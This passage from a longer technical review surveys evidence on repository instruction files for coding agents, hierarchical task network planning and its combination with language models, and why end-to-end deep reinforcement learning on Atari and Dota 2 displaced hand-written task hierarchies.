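Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, checked the code from four combinations of model and harness on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from less-known ones whose developers had written their own files. Compared with having no file, files written by a language model lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5% in the first set and 2% in the second, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the machine-written ones. The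 machine-written files raised costs by 20% and 23% in the two sets, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

The instruction files did influence the agents. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used uv 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. Agents given these files also ran more tests and read more of the repository, which helps explain the extra cost. Repository overviews were common but didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner. One of the smaller models spent steps finding and reading the instruction file, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already put it in the model's input.

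Coding agents may follow instructions less reliably as a session goes on. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested a deliberately trivial instruction and found that compliance tended to fall as the agent wrote more code. Lengthening the configuration file from 25 to 500 lines had no detectable effect, and neither did a contradictory instruction in a second file.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, looked at why the files make so little difference to correctness. He ran two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on up to 17 tasks from three repositories, with no file, with the full file always in the model's input, or with a set of topic pages to consult when needed. Claude Code passed 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of its runs in these conditions, and Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. The test was small, and Khatri estimates that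 it would have missed even a 30-point effect 43% of the time. His analysis of near misses is more informative. In one, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that tried again after a failure. The repository's file contained nothing that would have prevented this poor design choice.

One warning did change how an agent worked. The file for opshin, a compiler, included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with the file always present, and 1.67 times with the topic pages. Its working time fell by about 24%. This effect came from only five tasks, and Khatri found it after the fact, but it makes sense because an agent can't tell how slow a test suite is until it has run it.

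Covering more kinds of information doesn't reliably help either. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) had agents rebuild five small Python libraries from only an instruction file. They tried all 31 combinations of five kinds of content, including descriptions of functions, testing advice and steps for rebuilding the library. Files with all five kinds didn't reliably produce better code. The most useful kind depended on the model. GPT-5.4 had its highest rate of passing every test with steps for rebuilding, while Gemma 4 had its highest rate of passing some tests with descriptions of functions. But rebuilding a whole library from a description is an unusual job, and even GPT-5.4 passed every test in only about 13% of cases.

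The clearest gain in correctness came from a file that a program had revised in response to failures. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) started with a summary of each repository and some generic advice. A language model then invented ten practice bugs, tried to fix them, judged its own attempts and revised the file, repeating this three to five times. On real bugs, the agent solved 33.0% with the revised file, 28.3% with the original file and 25.5% with no file. The revised file helped the agent find the right place to work, and the agent produced a testable patch on 14.5 percentage points more of the tasks than it did with no file, but each testable patch was no more likely to be correct.

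Shepard and Albrecht used a small model and limited how much text it could take in at once, so a stronger agent might gain less. The revised files were also 63% longer than the originals, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better advice from the effect of more advice. Guidance tuned for one model also disrupted another model's work.

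## How does a planner use written task decompositions, and can language models write them?

A planner needs a model of the world, which describes the starting state and what each action requires and changes. The planner can then test a sequence of actions by calculation instead of trying it out.

In classical planning, the designer supplies the actions and a goal, and the planner looks for any sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner instead starts with a task and the designer's methods for breaking it into smaller tasks. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) traces HTN planning to NOAH, a planner from 1975.

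### The bridge as a task network

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planners distinguish between primitive and compound tasks. The agent can carry out a primitive task directly, and an operator describes the task's precondition (what must be true first) and effects. The planner has to break up a compound task using a method, which has a precondition and a list of subtasks. The designer can leave some of the subtasks unordered.

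Here is the bridge task in a simplified version of the notation for SHOP2, a planner that Nau, Au and colleagues (2011) describe in *SHOP2*:

```
method make_bridge
    needs:     nothing
    subtasks:  get(wood) and get(iron), in any order;
               then go_to(factory); then build

method get(material)
    needs:     a source of the material on the map
    subtasks:  go_to(source); then collect(material)

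operator go_to(place)
    needs:     a path to the place
    changes:   the agent is at the place and nowhere else

operator collect(material)
    needs:     the agent is at a source of the material
    changes:   the agent has the material

operator build
    needs:     the agent is at the factory with wood and iron
    changes:   the bridge exists; the wood and iron are gone
```

SHOP2 plans in the order in which the agent will act, so it always knows what state the world would be in. It could handle the bridge as follows:

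1. `make_bridge` is compound, so the planner replaces it with the subtasks of its method.
2. Nothing has to come before `get(wood)` or `get(iron)`, so the planner can start with either. Suppose it picks `get(iron)` and replaces it with `go_to(deposit)` and `collect(iron)`.
3. `go_to(deposit)` is primitive and a path exists. The planner adds it to the plan and moves the agent in its model.
4. It does the same with `collect(iron)`, and the agent in the model now has iron.
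5. It replaces `get(wood)` with `go_to(tree)` and `collect(wood)`, and adds both to the plan.
6. It adds `go_to(factory)` and `build`. No tasks remain, so it returns the plan of six actions.

If a precondition fails, the planner backtracks to an earlier choice and tries another. This can happen here because "in any order" also lets the planner mix the steps of the two subtasks. After step 3, it could switch to `get(wood)` and send the agent to the tree before the agent has collected the iron. `collect(iron)` would then fail, and the planner would have to backtrack. SHOP2's `:immediate` keyword prevents such interruptions.

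The plan above is still correct on the earlier line, even though getting the iron first more than doubles the walk there, and by default SHOP2 returns the first correct plan it finds. The designer can instead assign each walk its length and have SHOP2 search for the plan with the smallest total. But when Nau and colleagues tried this on competition problems without a time limit, the search finished in acceptable time only on the very smallest problems. They relied mainly on sorting the alternatives so that SHOP2 tried the most promising ones first.

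The partial program for the bridge also did not fix the order, but its learner had to build many bridges to find the better order. An HTN planner can compare the two orders before the agent acts. However, it does not learn from the results, and its plan is only as good as its model. A SHOP2 operator has only one outcome, so in Parr and Russell's maze, where moves sometimes took the agent the wrong way, such a planner would have to replan each time that happened.

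Methods are as binding as a partial program, since SHOP2 considers only the plans that its methods can produce.

### What methods can express

A method can contain its own task. For example, "clear the forest" might mean "cut down one tree, then clear the forest", with a second method that stops when no trees are left. Erol, Hendler and Nau showed in 1994 that methods make HTN planning strictly more expressive than classical planning. The solutions to a classical problem always form a regular set, meaning a finite-state machine could recognise them. Methods work more like the rules of a grammar, and can require a plan to contain any number of one action followed by exactly the same number of another, which no finite-state machine can check.

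The drawback is that HTN planning is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every HTN problem whether a plan exists. Nau and colleagues note that it remains undecidable even if tasks and facts have no arguments, which limits the world to finitely many states. The difficulty comes from combining recursion with unordered tasks. Two unordered tasks can each generate a sequence of actions from their own grammar, while the preconditions force them to advance in step. A plan then exists only if the two grammars can produce the same sequence, and no algorithm can decide this for every pair of grammars.

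In a world with finitely many states, the problem becomes decidable if we remove either recursion or unordered tasks. Without recursion, a task has only finitely many decompositions, and the planner can check them all. With a fixed order, each task finishes before the next one starts, so the planner only needs to know which states each task can lead to from each starting state. This list is finite, and a program can compute it. The bridge methods contain no recursion, so the problem is decidable for them even with the unordered pair.

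The extra expressiveness can also save the designer work. Nau and colleagues found it fairly easy to write a complicated transport problem as an HTN, but needed several months to express it in the competition's standard language for classical planners.

### The 2002 competition

Three of the fourteen planners in the 2002 International Planning Competition, including SHOP2, used knowledge that their teams had written for each domain, such as transport or satellite scheduling. SHOP2 solved 899 of 904 problems, more than any other planner. But the organisers, Long and Fox, gave the main prize for hand-coded planners to TLPlan, which solved all 894 problems it attempted (*The 3rd International Planning Competition*, 2011). Unlike SHOP2's methods, which describe what to try, TLPlan's rules describe bad states to avoid and leave everything else open.

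Among the fully automated planners, LPG solved the most problems, 372 of the 428 it attempted. This total isn't comparable with SHOP2's, because the hand-coded planners had a larger set of problems, many of them big. FF, another automated planner, also tried 76 of the problems meant for the hand-coded planners and solved 70.

Even on identical problems, the comparison would favour the hand-coded planners, whose teams had spent up to two months studying the domains and testing their rules. One competitor told Long and Fox that the results would have been significantly worse with less time to prepare. Long and Fox had hoped to measure this effort but found no useful way to do it. They also point out that nobody can separate the planner's contribution from the rules' contribution.

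One set of satellite problems shows how programmers can help a planner by using information that the goals leave out. The stated goals were almost trivial, such as pointing each satellite at a target, but the score depended on how much data the satellites collected along the way. FF produced plans that met the goals but collected no data. SHOP2 and TLPlan produced plans that collected a lot of data, because their programmers knew how the organisers would score the plans.

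Hand-written knowledge can also be wrong. In the 2000 competition, the judges disqualified SHOP2's predecessor, SHOP, from two domains because mistakes in the team's domain descriptions had led to incorrect plans. For the 2002 competition, the team wrote a program to translate the official action definitions, then added their methods by hand.

HTN planners didn't return to the competition until 2020, when it introduced a separate HTN track in which every planner receives the same methods. This removes the advantage of having better methods, but it also means the track doesn't test how useful the methods are.

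### Where people have used it

The clearest success outside research competitions is in the card game bridge, where Nau and colleagues report that HTN-style planning code helped the program Bridge Baron win the 1997 world championship of computer bridge. A version of SHOP also generated plans in HICAP, a system for planning evacuations. *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020) lists later applications of SHOP2 at the research company SIFT, including air operations, drones, cyber security and experiments in synthetic biology. Apart from the championship, these examples show that HTN planning was used, but not that it worked better than an alternative.

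*HTN Planning as a Coordination Layer for Multi-Server MCP Tool Orchestration* (2026) proposes applying HTN planning to software tools for language models. The planner arranges calls to tools on several servers, using methods written as Python functions. The stated advantage over a language model's plan is that the planner always produces the same plan from the same inputs, in a form a program can verify.

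All of these systems need someone to write the methods, which Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2025) describe in *ChatHTN* as a long-standing bottleneck. Researchers have recently tried three uses of language models: replacing the planner, writing its methods, and guiding its search through methods people have already written.

### Replacing the planner

The simplest approach is to have the language model write the whole plan. Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Roadmap to Guide the Integration of LLMs in Hierarchical Planning* as a baseline for later work. They gave Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B problems from 15 domains of the 2023 competition and asked it for a plan and its decomposition. They used none of the usual techniques for improving a model's answers.

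The model produced 190 plans in the right format, but only 25 were correct, reported as about 4% of the problems. It also produced 16 decompositions in the right format, none of them correct. Eighteen of the 25 correct plans were for the card game FreeCell. PandaDealer, the planner that won the competition's main total-order category, did worst on FreeCell, scoring 0.13 there compared with 0.80 on average, on a scale where 1 means a plan as good as the reference plan.

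This baseline used a 2024 model and a single prompt, so it is weak evidence of what newer models can do. Its more lasting result is that a plan can look right and be wrong. The official competition verifier caught the errors here, but an agent that carries out a language model's plan without a symbolic planner may have no such check.

### Writing the methods

ChatHTN plans the way SHOP does, using methods to break up compound tasks. It asks ChatGPT to break up a task only when no method applies or every applicable method has failed.

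Suppose the designer of the bridge task forgot to write a method for getting iron. ChatHTN sends ChatGPT the task `get(iron)`, its preconditions and intended effect ("the agent has iron"), the current state and the list of operators. It then prompts ChatGPT to turn its answer into a sequence of primitive tasks. The planner adds this sequence to its task list, followed by a *verifier task*, which has the intended effect as its precondition and does not change the state.

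If ChatGPT returns only `collect(iron)`, the planner rejects it because the precondition check fails when the agent isn't at the deposit. If ChatGPT returns only `go_to(deposit)`, the agent can carry it out, but the planner still rejects it because the verifier finds that the agent has no iron. ChatHTN also adds verifiers after hand-written methods, because Muñoz-Avila and colleagues found that ChatGPT's sequences could interact with good methods and produce a wrong plan.

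Muñoz-Avila and colleagues prove that ChatHTN is sound: any plan it returns achieves the stated effects of the tasks. The proof assumes that the operators are accurate, so a plan can still fail in the real world. It also covers only the effects that the designer wrote down, so the verifier would accept a plan from ChatGPT that gets iron but cuts down every tree on the route. ChatGPT can use any operator, so the designer would have to put restrictions on what the agent does in the operators rather than in the methods.

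Soundness also does not guarantee that ChatHTN will find a plan when one exists. ChatGPT gives different answers to the same prompt, so Muñoz-Avila and colleagues allowed five attempts at each problem. They tested one sample problem in each of three small domains (parcel delivery, housework, and search and rescue), removing either one method or all the methods for one task. ChatHTN found a plan in every such case they list, although one delivery case took all five attempts. When they made a problem unsolvable, ChatGPT still proposed a solution, but the verifier rejected it.

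The original ChatHTN discards each answer after using it. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) turns successful answers into reusable methods. Its program replaces specific objects with variables, so "go to deposit 3 and collect iron" becomes "go to a source and collect its material". It then works backwards from the intended effect to find the preconditions. To have the material at the end, the agent must be at a source when it collects. Walking there meets that condition, so the method's only preconditions are that a source exists and that a path leads to it.

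Their planner solved at least as many problems as ChatHTN with fewer calls to ChatGPT. A call takes several seconds, while applying a method takes a few hundred nanoseconds. They deleted the learned methods after every problem, so the savings came only from repeated tasks within a single problem, such as rescuing a second survivor. Keeping the methods between problems might save more calls, but they didn't test this.

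ChatHTN needs a person to write the operators and the intended effects. Asking a language model for everything is much harder. Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 2,270 planning problems described in ordinary language. They asked for two formal versions of each problem, one for a classical planner and one for an HTN planner. The figures below show how many versions passed each successive check:

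| Check | Classical version | HTN version |
|---|---|---|
| The program could extract all the parts | 757 (33.4%) | 903 (39.8%) |
| The planner could load the result | 461 (20.3%) | 30 (1.3%) |
| The planner found a plan | 401 (17.7%) | 17 (0.7%) |

The problem descriptions spelled out the actions but contained no decompositions, so the model had to invent the hierarchy and write it in the correct notation. It also had no chance to correct errors. Even the 17 successes may include mistakes, since a planner can find a plan when the model's output doesn't match the description. In one example from Puerta-Merino and colleagues, a method for moving a block to the table leaves out the step that takes the block off its stack. The planner accepts the method and returns a plan that is probably incomplete.

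### Guiding the search

A planner often has many methods to choose from, so it uses a heuristic, a function that estimates how much work remains from a given point, and explores the points with low estimates first. Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had nine language models write heuristics as Python code for domains whose methods already existed. A bad heuristic can make their planner, Pytrich, run out of time or memory, but it can't cause Pytrich to accept an incorrect plan.

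Suppose `get(material)` in the bridge task has a second method, "if you already have it, do nothing". A standard heuristic called TDG adds up the number of actions in the shortest decomposition of each remaining task. The shortest decomposition of `get(wood)` now contains no actions, so TDG gives the same low estimate whether or not the agent has wood. A heuristic written for this domain could check the inventory and count two actions if the wood is missing.

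For each domain, Meneguzzi and colleagues gave every model the full domain description, two example problems and a working heuristic from another domain. They asked for a batch of candidates, twenty per domain in the case of Claude Opus 4.6, and tested them on the smallest problem. They then compared the results with TDG, with a second standard heuristic called LMCo, and with PANDA, a planner whose heuristics had powered the winners of every total-order track in 2023. Coverage is the number of problems solved within 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory, out of 180 in seven domains:

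| System | Coverage | Chosen separately for each problem, in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Generated heuristics, best of all | 155 | Model, heuristic and search algorithm |
| PANDA, strongest configuration | 153 | Search algorithm |
| Generated heuristics, model and search algorithm fixed in advance | 143 | Heuristic |
| TDG in Pytrich | 132 | Search algorithm |
| LMCo in Pytrich | 130 | Search algorithm |

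The top row is an upper limit, because nobody could know in advance which model and heuristic would suit each problem. The fixed version is more realistic, but it still counts the chosen model's best candidate for each problem. A user who had to choose a single heuristic for all of them might solve fewer than 143 problems.

Some of the differences come from the planners rather than the heuristics. PANDA solved all 20 problems in a domain called Robot, while Pytrich solved 11 with each heuristic in the comparison. On the three largest problems in the Rover domain, PANDA ran out of time before starting its search, but Pytrich solved them even with TDG.

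Meneguzzi and colleagues also counted expanded nodes, the points in the search from which the planner generated possible next steps. On the 143 problems that both systems solved, the best generated heuristics expanded fewer nodes than PANDA on 92, and the median ratio of their node count to PANDA's was 0.88. They caution that the two planners count different things, so this is weak evidence. Within Pytrich, where the counts are comparable, the best generated heuristics expanded fewer nodes than TDG on 107 of 132 shared problems. This advantage disappeared when the model and search algorithm were fixed in advance, with a median ratio of 1.00.

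The benefit depended on the domain. In Barman, a bartending domain where TDG has the weakness described above, the planner typically needed about 2% as many nodes with the best generated heuristics as with TDG. In Towers, at most one method applies in any state, which leaves almost no choices for a heuristic to guide.

Of 928 generated programs, 563 passed a basic check of the code and 482 solved at least one problem. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 produced no usable heuristic in five of the six domains they attempted, mostly because their code didn't fit Pytrich's interface. Other failures were harder to notice. In the Depots domain, 44 programs all expanded the same number of nodes on every problem, most of them because they looked up a value that Pytrich doesn't store. One of these returned an estimate of zero everywhere, which gave the planner no guidance, but it passed the initial test because the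 smallest problem was easy enough to solve without any.

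## Why did end-to-end deep learning displace written hierarchies after 2013?

In end-to-end learning, one network learns to turn raw input into actions without being told how the task breaks into parts. The approach became prominent in reinforcement learning when Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play seven games for the Atari 2600 home console using only the picture and the score. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, calls learning "from pixels to policy" a major achievement. In the decade after 2013, most work on hard control problems used end-to-end learning, and few researchers wrote hierarchies by hand.

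### The deep Q-network

The system, called a deep Q-network (DQN), is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. The network takes the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs an estimated Q-value for each joystick action.

Q-learning with a neural network can be unstable. Successive screens look almost the same, so the network trains on many near-copies of one situation, and every change to its weights also changes the targets it is trying to match. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), dealt with both problems. Their agent stores its last million steps and trains on random samples from this memory. It also calculates the targets with an older copy of the network, which it replaces only from time to time. Training reduces the average squared error:

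$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-) - Q(s, a; \theta)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's current weights and $\theta^-$ the older copy's. The expression is the Q-learning error, except that it is squared and uses the older copy.

The 2015 version of DQN played 49 games. It beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of them and scored more than 75% of a professional tester's result on 29. A separate network was trained for each game, with the same design and settings. Apart from the assumption that its input was images, the system was given only the score, the number of available actions and the number of lives left.

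None of the methods that DQN beat used written hierarchies. The strongest were mostly linear learners that used hand-designed visual features. The comparison therefore showed that a network could learn better features than people had written for these games, but it didn't test whether a network needed a written breakdown of the task. One of the 49 games was a much closer test of that.

### A key, a door and 24 rooms

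In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground maze full of traps, keys and locked doors. To earn anything in the first room, the player has to climb down several ladders, cross the floor and reach a key, which is worth 100 points. Taking the key back to a door earns another 300. The game poses the same problem as the bridge task, but requires a much longer sequence of actions before the first reward.

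DQN scored 0. *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes this to exploration, noting that the agent never reached a rewarding state. Gorila, a version of DQN trained in parallel on many machines, averaged 4.16 points, equivalent to one key every 24 games.

Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the learner some task structure. They wrote a detector that picks out objects on the screen, such as the key, the ladders and the doors, and every object became a possible goal. Their agent, h-DQN, has two networks:

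1. The upper network looks at the screen and chooses an object as the goal.
2. The lower network receives the screen with the goal's location marked on it, and chooses joystick actions until the character reaches the object or dies.
3. The lower network gets a reward for reaching the object, whether or not the game awards any points. The upper network learns from the game's own points.

In terms of options, the designers specified where each subtask ended, and the agent learned how to carry it out and when to choose it. The lower network practised on randomly chosen goals for about 2.3 million steps, and then both networks trained together for another 2 million. By the end, the agent earned around 400 points per game, the combined score for the key and the door. Kulkarni and colleagues listed abilities the agent would still need to play the whole game, including discovering objects by itself,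 short-term memory and interrupting a subtask.

Other researchers helped the agent in different ways. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, started training from positions that human players had reached, and reported a substantial improvement over earlier methods. Bellemare and colleagues (2016) added a novelty reward that was larger for screens the agent had rarely seen. Their agent found 15 of the 24 rooms without a hand-written definition of a key.

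Two years later, *Deep Abstract Q-Networks* (Roderick, Grimm and Tellex, 2018) compared a written abstraction with that novelty reward. An expert reduced each screen to twelve facts: the character's location (the room, and one of nine squares within it), the state of each of four keys and six doors, and the number of keys in hand. A planner used these facts to choose where to go next, and deep Q-networks learned the joystick movements. The agent had to explore to learn how the rooms connected.

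After 50 million frames, the agent had found six rooms, compared with 15 for Bellemare and colleagues' agent and two for an improved DQN. It had found every room reachable without passing a timed trap, such as a bridge that vanishes and reappears. The twelve facts did not include the timing of the traps, and random movements never got the character past them, so the agent never learned that anything lay beyond.

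The result was different when the character had only one life. Normally, a character that dies keeps its keys and returns to where it entered the room, so an agent can grab the first key, die on purpose and restart close to the doors. With one life, it has to walk back. The agent with the written abstraction still found six rooms, while neither of the others left the first. The comparison is limited because Roderick and colleagues ran their agent only once and had to build their own version of the novelty agent, which found only 7 to 10 rooms in the normal game. But they also give a reason to expect the result, which is that the novelty reward treated the key and the character's position as independent, so walking back through familiar squares with a new key hardly counted as novel.

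The program in *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) saves the positions it has reached, restores the game to one of them and explores from there. One version shrank screens drastically so that similar ones counted as the same place, and it averaged over 43,000 points. Another version grouped positions by facts about the game, such as the room and the number of keys held, and averaged over 650,000. Written knowledge was therefore still very valuable in 2019, although it described the situation rather than the order of the subtasks. Even the version without these facts had some help, since *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes the shrinking step as highly specific to Atari.

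Agent57 finally passed the human baseline on all 57 games in the expanded benchmark, including Montezuma's Revenge. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, used no written hierarchy and no game-specific knowledge. The agent learns 32 policies, each with its own reward:

$$r_j = r^{e} + \beta_j\, r^{i}$$

The game supplies $r^{e}$, and $r^{i}$ is a novelty reward. A policy with a large $\beta_j$ mainly explores, while one with $\beta_j = 0$ is trained only to score points. Before each game, a selection rule picks a policy, favouring those that have recently scored well. In the bridge task, the agent would receive this kind of novelty reward the first few times it held wood, but also the first few times it held grass, which is useless here.

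Agent57 needed far more practice than a human player. It passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but the last game, Skiing, took 78 billion, or about 41 years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames per second. The professional tester in 2015 had practised each game for about two hours.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing the team video game Dota 2, makes around 20,000 decisions in a match of about 45 minutes. In a 2018 post, OpenAI wrote that researchers, including its own, had generally expected such long horizons to need fundamental advances such as hierarchical reinforcement learning. Instead, a standard learning method worked at a large enough scale. The system played the equivalent of 180 years of Dota a day against itself, and in April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none.

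People had still written a good deal of knowledge into it, as OpenAI's 2018 post and *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explain:

- Scripts decided the order in which heroes bought items and acquired abilities, which items they kept in reserve, and what the courier that carries their items did.
- The reward included payments for progress, such as gaining gold and destroying towers, and penalties for setbacks such as dying.
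- In the 2018 version, the training program assigned heroes to parts of the map and penalised them for leaving too early.
- The network received thousands of numbers describing the match, such as health and positions, instead of pixels.

OpenAI also limited matches to 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes. None of these choices set out a hierarchy of subtasks for playing the match, but the assignments to parts of the map resemble advice, because they shaped early behaviour and then stopped applying. The agent beat the champions with the scripts in place, though Berner and colleagues believed it could eventually do better without them.

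### Pixels without symbols

A written hierarchy relies on conditions that can be tested, such as which materials are still missing. These are easy to check on the bridge grid, but an Atari screen is only an array of colours. To use written goals, Kulkarni and colleagues had to build an object detector for a single game, and they described finding objects without such help as an open problem.

This explains why written hierarchies were unattractive for Atari, but it explains much less about OpenAI Five, where the game supplied health, positions and other facts in symbolic form. The designers could have written subtasks that tested those facts, and they did write scripts for buying items, but they left the fighting and strategy to the network. Policy sketches are another exception, because the subtask names in a sketch need no detector.

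### The rules of the benchmark

The Atari benchmark tested whether one method could play many games. According to Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, methods were expected to make minimal assumptions and use no game-specific information. Even a good hierarchy written for Montezuma's Revenge would have violated that expectation, and its designer would have needed to write another for each of the other 56 games. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), introducing DQN to a general audience in *From Pixels to Actions*, emphasised that it worked "out of the box" on very different games.

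The scoring also gave researchers little reason to work on the games where structure would help most. They usually reported a normalised score:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}} \times 100\%$$

On the normalized scale, a random player scores 0% and the human baseline is 100%. Many papers compared agents by their mean or median score over all the games. Raising Montezuma's Revenge from 0% to 100% adds less than 2 points to the mean of 57 games. MuZero, an agent that plans with a model it has learned, scored 27,469% on Beam Rider, which adds about 482 points to the mean. MuZero had a higher mean than Agent57, although it did no better than a random player on Venture and passed the human baseline on only 51 of the 57 games.

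This explanation has the most direct evidence of the five, at least for Atari. However, it explains only what researchers tried to build, not how well a written hierarchy would have worked. Their preferences also partly determined the benchmark, since researchers more interested in hand-written knowledge might have chosen different tests.

### Cheap simulation

A written hierarchy mainly reduces the practice an agent needs, as it did in Parr and Russell's maze. That matters a lot if a robot has to take every step in the real world, but much less if a simulator can run thousands of games at once. The 2015 DQN used about 38 days of play for each game, Agent57 used up to 41 years, and OpenAI Five used tens of thousands of years. In each case, running more simulations was easier for the laboratory than working out the task's structure.

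Agents needed a better way to explore, not just more simulation, to improve on Montezuma's Revenge. Kapturowski and colleagues point out that several large distributed agents did very well on most Atari games but still performed poorly on this one. Plentiful simulation then made it practical to reward agents for novelty, even though this leads them to many things that turn out to be useless.

General methods later came to need less practice too. Kapturowski and colleagues improved Agent57's learning method and passed the human baseline on all 57 games with 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play, 200 times fewer than Agent57 had needed. The improvements included propagating the learning signal from rare rewards faster and training all the policies on every policy's experience. None of them used knowledge of a particular game. A better general method could therefore save some of the same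 practice that a hierarchy would have saved.

### A ceiling on performance

A hierarchy that the agent must follow can exclude the best policy, as Dietterich showed with his taxi problem. Similarly, Winder, Milani and colleagues (2019) argue in *Planning with Abstract Learned Models While Learning Transferable Subtasks* that HAMs, MAXQ and most work on options encode the designer's preconceptions and bias.

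Roderick and colleagues' agent stopped at the timed traps because its low-level exploration was weak. Its abstraction did not forbid crossing them, but the agent explored each square with random actions, which never succeeded. Roderick and colleagues suggested adding a novelty reward at that level. The abstraction was also incomplete, and a finer description of the traps might have helped.

The timing also counts against the explanation that researchers abandoned written goals because such goals limit performance. In 2016, an agent with written goals scored 400 points on Montezuma's Revenge, while a standard DQN scored almost nothing, so researchers who turned away from written goals had not yet reached such a limit. They may have expected one, and Agent57 later gave them some support, but nobody has given a well-designed hierarchy for this game a comparable amount of training.

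### Hierarchies that agents learn

Many researchers still wanted hierarchies but preferred the agent to learn them. In the option-critic architecture (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2017), the designer chooses only the number of options. The agent adjusts each option's policy and stopping rule to increase the reward for the whole task. Roderick and colleagues note that the architecture brought no improvement on long-horizon games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Venture.

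FeUdal networks (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) have a manager and a worker. The manager picks a direction in a feature space it has learned, and the worker gets a reward for changing the situation in that direction. FeUdal networks work like h-DQN without the object detector. They scored higher on Montezuma's Revenge than earlier methods, according to Roderick and colleagues, but they explored fewer rooms than the agents with novelty rewards.

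HIRO (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar idea to simulated robots. Every few steps, the upper policy asks for a change in the robot's state, such as a new position, and the lower policy gets a reward for coming close to it. The lower policy keeps improving, so an old instruction may no longer produce the movement that followed it at the time. HIRO therefore relabels its stored experience with instructions that fit what the robot actually did. (Nachum and colleagues later asked how much of the benefit of such hierarchies comes from better exploration.)

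These methods still leave some decisions to the designer. Winder and colleagues point out that HIRO fixes the number of levels in advance, and that its goals aren't explicit subtasks. A person reading the goal "move 2 metres forward", for example, would not know whether the robot was fetching something or leaving the room.

Learned hierarchies competed with written ones for researchers' attention, but agents with no explicit hierarchy outperformed both in the comparisons described here. Neither Agent57 nor OpenAI Five learned a hierarchy of subtasks. These results fit better with the view that large amounts of simulated practice had made any hierarchy less necessary. If the only problem with written hierarchies had been that people wrote them, learned ones should have replaced them in the strongest systems.

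### "The Bitter Lesson" and its critics

Richard Sutton, who had helped develop options, made this view a general claim about artificial intelligence in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that methods that use growing computing power, above all search and learning, eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the problem. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he wrote, built-in knowledge helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from a more general method that used more computation.

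Sutton did not discuss task hierarchies. Agent57 fits his pattern well, and its developers say the method takes advantage of a great deal of computation. The Go-Explore result fits only the first half of the pattern, because adding facts about the game raised the score about fifteenfold, but the experiment could not show whether the advantage would last.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that the successful systems contain much more human ingenuity than Sutton allowed. People designed convolutional networks, for instance, to treat an object much the same way wherever it appears in a picture. Brooks also objected that learning methods need far more data than people do, and that comparisons between methods should count the computation and energy they use. DQN supports his point about design, because it uses a convolutional network. However,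 Sutton had already accepted convolution as one of the few built-in ideas worth keeping. Convolution helps with almost any picture, whereas an instruction like "get the key first" helps with one game, so part of the disagreement is over how general knowledge must be before it stops counting as built-in knowledge of the problem.

Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, put more weight on data in *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?* (2019). He argued that a learner can do without human assumptions only if it has enough data; otherwise, human knowledge has to fill the gap. His argument is useful for interpreting the Atari results, because a simulator provides as much data as the laboratory can pay for. It also implies that written structure will last longest where practice is slow, expensive or dangerous. Similar debates have since arisen about language-model agents.

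### Where written structure stayed

Commercial game developers kept using written hierarchies. Halo 2 (2004) chooses its enemies' actions with a behaviour tree, a written hierarchy of behaviours that the game checks repeatedly to find one that suits the situation. Killzone 2 (2009) uses an HTN planner for its computer-controlled players. Game designers usually want opponents that are fun to play against and easy to adjust, rather than a learning agent that players can't beat. Robotics researchers later adopted behaviour trees from the games industry.

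Factories also kept written task structure. An engineer typically programs an industrial robot by recording positions and writing the order in which the robot visits them, with checks for events such as a part arriving. The robot has little to learn when every car body arrives in the same place, and a single exploratory movement could damage the robot or injure someone.

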